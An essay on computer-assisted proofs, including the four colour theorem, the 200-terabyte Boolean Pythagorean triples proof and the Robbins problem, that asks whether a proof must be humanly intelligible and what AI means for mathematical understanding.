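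The proof of the four colour theorem is the best-known example of a proof that people could explain only in part. According to the theorem, four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions have different colours.

Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with as few regions as possible. It can't have a region with three or fewer neighbours. If it did, you could leave that region blank and colour the rest with four colours, because the rest is a smaller map. The blank region's neighbours would use at most three colours, so one would be left for it. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken extended this idea to larger arrangements of regions. They listed arrangements, at least one of which must appear in the smallest map that needs five colours, and used a computer to show that none of them can.

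A reader can use the blank-region argument to prove that six colours are always enough, since every map has a region with at most five neighbours. She can also see that four colours take much more work because a region with four or five neighbours may leave no colour free. But nobody can give her one common reason why all the arrangements on the list work. In *The Science of Brute Force*, Marijn Heule and Oliver Kullmann, who produce much larger proofs of this type, call the four-colour proof small by modern standards, with only hundreds of cases.

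In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued that the computer-assisted proof of the four-color theorem was not a traditional proof. He required a proof to be convincing, formalizable and surveyable. A surveyable proof is one that mathematicians can go through themselves. He considered the computer run a well-designed experiment that filled a gap in the argument, and he thought that accepting the result as a theorem would change the meaning of "proof". The philosopher Paul Teller replied that surveyability is a matter of degree and depends on the reader. He argued that we don't reject a proof because students can't follow it, so we shouldn't reject one because professionals find it difficult.

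The four color theorem has had a formal proof since 2005. This resolves most of Tymoczko's worry that the proof relied on a computer experiment, because the theorem no longer depends on an unchecked program. But a mathematician who works through a proof herself usually gains some idea of why the theorem is true as well as confidence that it is, and the formal proof gives her only the confidence.

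### Two hundred terabytes

Heule and Kullmann explain their method with a small problem. Colour each number from 1 to 9 red or blue, and try to avoid having three different numbers a, b and c of the same colour with a + b = c. For the numbers from 1 to 8, you can do this by making 1, 2, 4 and 8 red and the rest blue. When 9 is included, all 512 colourings fail. You don't have to try them all, because a few choices force the others. The colours are interchangeable, so suppose that 1 is blue.

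| Choice | Forced colours, in order | Clash |
|---|---|---|
| 3 is blue | 2 and 4 red, 6 blue, 7 and 9 red | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| 3 is red, 5 is blue | 4 and 6 red, 7 and 9 blue, 2 red | 2 + 4 = 6 |
| 3 and 5 are red | 2 and 8 blue, 6 and 9 red | 3 + 6 = 9 |

In the first row, for example, 2 must be red because 1 and 3 are blue and 1 + 2 = 3. The table and the three mirror-image cases where 1 is red form a complete proof.

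The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether you can divide the positive integers into two parts so that neither part contains three numbers satisfying a² + b² = c². *Solving and Verifying the boolean Pythagorean Triples problem via Cube-and-Conquer* (Heule, Kullmann and Marek, 2016) proves that you can do this for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

They first discarded every triple containing a number that is in no other triple, because they could always place that number last. Repeating this left 3,745 numbers. They put 2,520, the number in the most triples, in one part, just as the table makes 1 blue. A program then split the problem into a million cases and split those into billions. In each of these smaller cases, a solver followed the forced choices to a contradiction, deriving new constraints from any dead ends along the way. This took about two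 days on 800 processor cores and produced a proof of almost 200 terabytes. *Efficient Certified Resolution Proof Checking* (2016) describes using formally verified software to check a reconstructed version of the proof. The check took 2,608 days of processor time.

A reader who has followed the table understands most of the method, but it is harder to explain why the answer is 7,825 and not 7,000 or 9,000. Heule and colleagues describe proofs of this kind as "a giant heap of random information" from a human point of view, but they do give a partial explanation. Once 2,520 is assigned to a part, each of 2,304 numbers falls in the same part in every valid division of the numbers up to 7,824. The numbers 5,180 and 5,865 are always in the first part, and 5,180² + 5,865² = 7,825², so 7,825 can't go there. It can't go in the second part either, because 625 and 7,800 are always there, and 625² +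 7,800² = 7,825².

This explanation is good but incomplete. It leaves out why those four numbers have fixed places, and the only known answer is the computation. A model could explain the method, give these two equations, and say that the rest is a search. That would be a full and honest account of the proof, but it would still disappoint a reader who wanted to know what is special about 7,825.

### Why there is a limit, and why it is that one

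Perhaps nothing is special about 7,825, but someone could still hope to explain the weaker theorem that a limit exists beyond which no division works. A related theorem of Issai Schur's shows how different explaining a limit's existence can be from explaining its exact value. If you divide the whole numbers from 1 to 326 into five parts, some part contains a, b and a + b, where a and b may be equal.

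The proof starts with the largest part, which has at least 66 numbers. Subtracting the smallest of them from each of the others gives 65 differences. If any difference is in the same part, that part contains two numbers and their sum. Otherwise the differences are all in the other four parts, and one of those contains at least 17 of them. Repeating the step with those 17 gives 16 new differences. These are also differences between numbers in the first part, so they can't be in that part either, which leaves three parts for them. Further repetitions leave 5 differences for two parts, then 2 for one, and finally 1 that can't be in any part.

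This argument takes a minute to follow and shows why there has to be a limit. It gives a limit of 326, but the smallest number that works is 161, and Heule's proof of that takes up 2 petabytes, ten times the size of the Pythagorean triples proof. The argument also doesn't work for Pythagorean triples, because the difference between two squares usually isn't a square. When Heule and Kullmann wrote their article, they knew of no ordinary proof that a limit exists for Pythagorean triples.

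A meaningful explanation could still be found later. In 2014 a program of the same kind settled a special case of the Erdős discrepancy problem, about how well balanced a sequence of +1s and −1s can stay, and Terence Tao later proved the full conjecture without a computer. People can also make a large computation smaller. At least five colours are needed to colour the plane so that points at distance 1 always have different colours, and this can be proved with a finite network of points. In *Brute trust*, Heule (2018) used proof-checking tools to find such a network with only 553 points. Heule calls this a step towards understanding why four colours aren't enough, but says the network is still hard for humans to understand.

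So the strongest objection is probably right about some exact numbers, although nobody has shown this for 7,825. It is weaker for the theorems mathematicians care about most, because those usually concern infinitely many cases, which no search can check one by one.

### The Robbins problem

A proof can also come out of a blind search and still make sense to people. Boolean algebra is the algebra of "or" and "not". Write x + y for "x or y" and n(x) for "not x". In the 1930s Edward Huntington showed that all its laws follow from three. The first two are that the order and the grouping of terms in a sum don't matter, and the third is

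n(n(x) + y) + n(n(x) + n(y)) = x.

Herbert Robbins asked whether one could replace the third law with

n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x.

This would be easy if one could assume that n(n(x)) = x. Substituting n(x) for x in Robbins's equation, applying n to both sides, and canceling the double negatives gives Huntington's equation. But the double-negative law is one of the laws to be proved, and without it the problem stayed open for about 60 years. Steve Winker proved by hand that it would be enough to show that every Robbins algebra has elements c and d with c + d = c.

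In 1996 a program called EQP proved that all Robbins algebras are Boolean after about eight days of searching. *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean* (McCune, 1996) reports that the program found the proof automatically. The search was difficult partly because EQP treated sums as the same if they differed only in order or grouping, so two equations could match in millions of ways. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Robbins equation* describes a rule that kept only the simplest matches, in some cases reducing millions to tens. The rule could have blocked every route to a proof, so it was more a useful gamble than an idea about Boolean algebra.

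The proof had only 15 steps, and people reworked it in several ways. McCune published simpler versions. In *Robbins Algebras vs. Boolean Algebras*, Grabowski (2001) formalized a version in another proof assistant, Mizar, using results by several people. In *The Robbins problem*, Kauffman (2001) rewrote the algebra in a different notation and argued that this made the proof accessible to humans. That is plausible, since the brackets in the equations above are hard to keep track of.

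EQP couldn't have explained any of this, so a proof can have an explanation that its finder can't give. But the case offers limited encouragement, because the highest-level step of the plan, to look for c and d, came from Winker before the search began. People afterwards mainly restated the proof in a readable form, and it isn't clear that this helps anyone solve a similar problem about other axioms. Success in explaining the fifteen steps of the Robbins proof is also little reason to expect the same for the million cases of the Pythagorean triples proof.

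### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

If some correct proofs can't be explained, mathematicians have to decide how to treat them. De Toffoli and Duede hold that a proof has to be shareable and intelligible. Their reason is that a proof lets a person believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word, since she can in principle check it herself.

Proof assistants weaken this reason. Anyone with a suitable computer can rerun the checker instead of taking a company's word for the result. They still have to trust the kernel and the machine, but these are more reliable than their own attention when reading a long proof. The best reply is that the checker gives them a reason to believe the theorem but none of the ideas that make it true. Weatherall and Wolfson go further in *Correctness, Artificial Intelligence, and the Epistemic Value of Mathematical Proof*, arguing that a formally correct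 proof can have no epistemic value and that a proof can have such value without being formally correct.

Defining "intelligible" is harder. If one person has to understand the whole proof, the classification of finite simple groups fails, because its proof is spread over thousands of pages and decades of work. If people only have to understand each part, the 200-terabyte proof about Pythagorean triples may pass, since each of its cases is a chain of simple steps. De Toffoli and Duede would presumably want to accept the first proof and reject the second. They would then have to require that a proof contain ideas about the theorem's own subject, not just steps that somebody can follow.

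Tao proposes a more practical rule, that authors shouldn't publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk on it. He considers a proof incomplete if no human can properly explain it, even if a computer has verified it. Heule could surely give an excellent talk on how the search works, but whether that talk would satisfy the rule depends on if the audience wanted to hear about the method or the result.

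### Is the answer only a proxy?

In September 2026, Tao and 24 other Fields medalists wrote in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding. Famous problems were useful targets because a solution was a sure sign of new ideas, which mathematicians then simplified over years until a student could learn them from a textbook. The medalists fear that producing answers ever faster will destroy this process.

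The Pythagorean triples problem is an early case of the proxy failing. Ronald Graham had offered $100 for a solution. The solution produced ideas about searching rather than the ideas about Pythagorean triples that mathematicians might have expected. The ideas about searching are still valuable, since engineers use similar searches to verify hardware.

Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees with much of the declaration but not with its ranking of goals. Some mathematicians solve problems to understand, and others try to understand so they can solve problems. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, with many people in between. For someone who mainly wants to solve problems, a correct answer is worth having even without an explanation. But Gowers called the Pythagorean triples proof "the most disgusting proof ever", as Heule recalls in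 Quanta Magazine's *To Have Machines Make Math Proofs, Turn Them Into a Puzzle* (2025).

Heule himself considers understanding "highly overrated" and trust undervalued. No living mathematician understands all of mathematics, and people build on results that others have checked. Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, similarly calls understanding "in some sense, a luxury" in *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026).

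They are right about people who only need to use a result. A railway passenger is better off with a reliable proof that the signals are safe than with an illuminating one that contains a mistake. Their view is less convincing for someone who wants to prove the next theorem. Heule and Kullmann conjecture that a limit also exists for three parts, but they managed to divide the numbers up to 10 million into three parts with no triple in any of them, so a search for the limit would have to be far larger than the last one. They think it conceivable that nobody will ever know the answer. An idea about why triples are unavoidable might help with this problem in a way that the 200-terabyte proof does not.

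M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher who wrote the other response to the declaration, agrees that mathematics is about understanding but asks why anyone should assume that AI will become extremely good at proving and not at explaining. That is a fair challenge for theorems that have an explanation, but it doesn't apply to a theorem that has none, since being better at explaining wouldn't help.

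### Formalizing as understanding

The number theorist Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Mathlib, sees formal proofs very differently from De Toffoli and Duede. In *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (Proofs and Prompts, 2026), he argues that people who formalize mathematics by hand come to understand it better, and that their formalizations record that understanding. Most of the work comes before writing any code, when the formalizer has to find the right level of generality, notice when a long calculation hides the main idea, and spot an argument that the textbook repeats without saying so.

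For example, the product of two sums of two squares is also a sum of two squares. Someone can formalize this theorem with `ring` without learning why it is true. The reason is that the norm of a product of Gaussian integers is the product of their norms. If they decide to prove that first, the Lean file preserves the decision for the next reader.

A machine can now produce the same kind of file, and Lean can accept it whether or not anyone understands it. Nuccio's argument, however, is explicitly about formalizing by hand, and he thinks it has very little to do with AI. He explains what a person gains from doing the work, but gives no reason to think she would gain the same from receiving 13 million finished lines. If he is right, handing the work to a model removes much of the benefit.

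### When the work is done

Idrissi takes a position between the medalists and Heule, and it fits the three cases best. He thinks knowing that a statement is true can have enormous value by itself, and he doubts that anyone could rank all proofs from good to bad, because an ugly proof and a conceptual one accomplish different things. But if an AI used a huge division into cases to answer a question that had bothered him for years, he wouldn't consider the work finished until he understood why the answer was true.

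Idrissi writes that such a proof may be one that "should" be replaced by a structural argument. For 7,825 there may be no structural argument to find, and then the work would never be finished. Idrissi could reply that people can still look for the part of the theorem that does have a reason, as Schur did for sums. He also presents his preferences as a matter of taste.

He uses models daily, and he complains that they spend several paragraphs on elementary details and mention the key point only in a turn of phrase that is easy to miss. A reader of such a text could easily conclude that the proof has no key point. Before she decides that the proof has no meaningful explanation, she should have it explained by someone or something better at explaining.

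### The reader's share of the work

Even when a good explanation exists, a reader may not understand it just by reading it. At about 11, Gowers tried to prove Fermat's Last Theorem and began by listing the differences between successive cubes. The cubes 1, 8, 27, 64 and 125 have differences 7, 19, 37 and 61. Those have differences 12, 18 and 24, which go up by 6 each time. He found that taking differences of nth powers n times always gives n!. This didn't prove Fermat's theorem, but it helped him understand differences of polynomials much better when he later learned about them.

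Tao describes a similar experience with Jean Bourgain's papers, which he found very frustrating when he was young. He came to understand how Bourgain thought by struggling through them, and eventually he sought them out. Collas (2026) argues more generally that people rebuild shared understanding "one journey at a time", and that nobody can mass-produce it.

These memories come from two exceptionally talented people, and Gowers warns that his is partly a reconstruction. Neither can know how well he would have understood the subject if someone had explained it clearly at the start. Many other readers must have struggled with Bourgain's papers and failed to understand them.

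Hamami and Morris hold that to understand a proof, a reader has to reproduce its decisions herself. If they are right, an explanation alone seems insufficient, whether a human or a machine wrote it. But if a person can learn from a good textbook by a human author, she could in principle learn from the same words written by a machine.

The main risk is that a model makes it too easy for a student to skip the work, because it will supply the next step whenever she asks. It could also encourage the work, as explorable proofs did when they led students to try more examples. If a child asked about the differences of cubes, a model could simply state the rule that taking differences of nth powers n times gives n!. Or it could suggest trying fourth powers, and let the child find that taking differences of 1, 16, 81, 256 and 625 four times gives 24.
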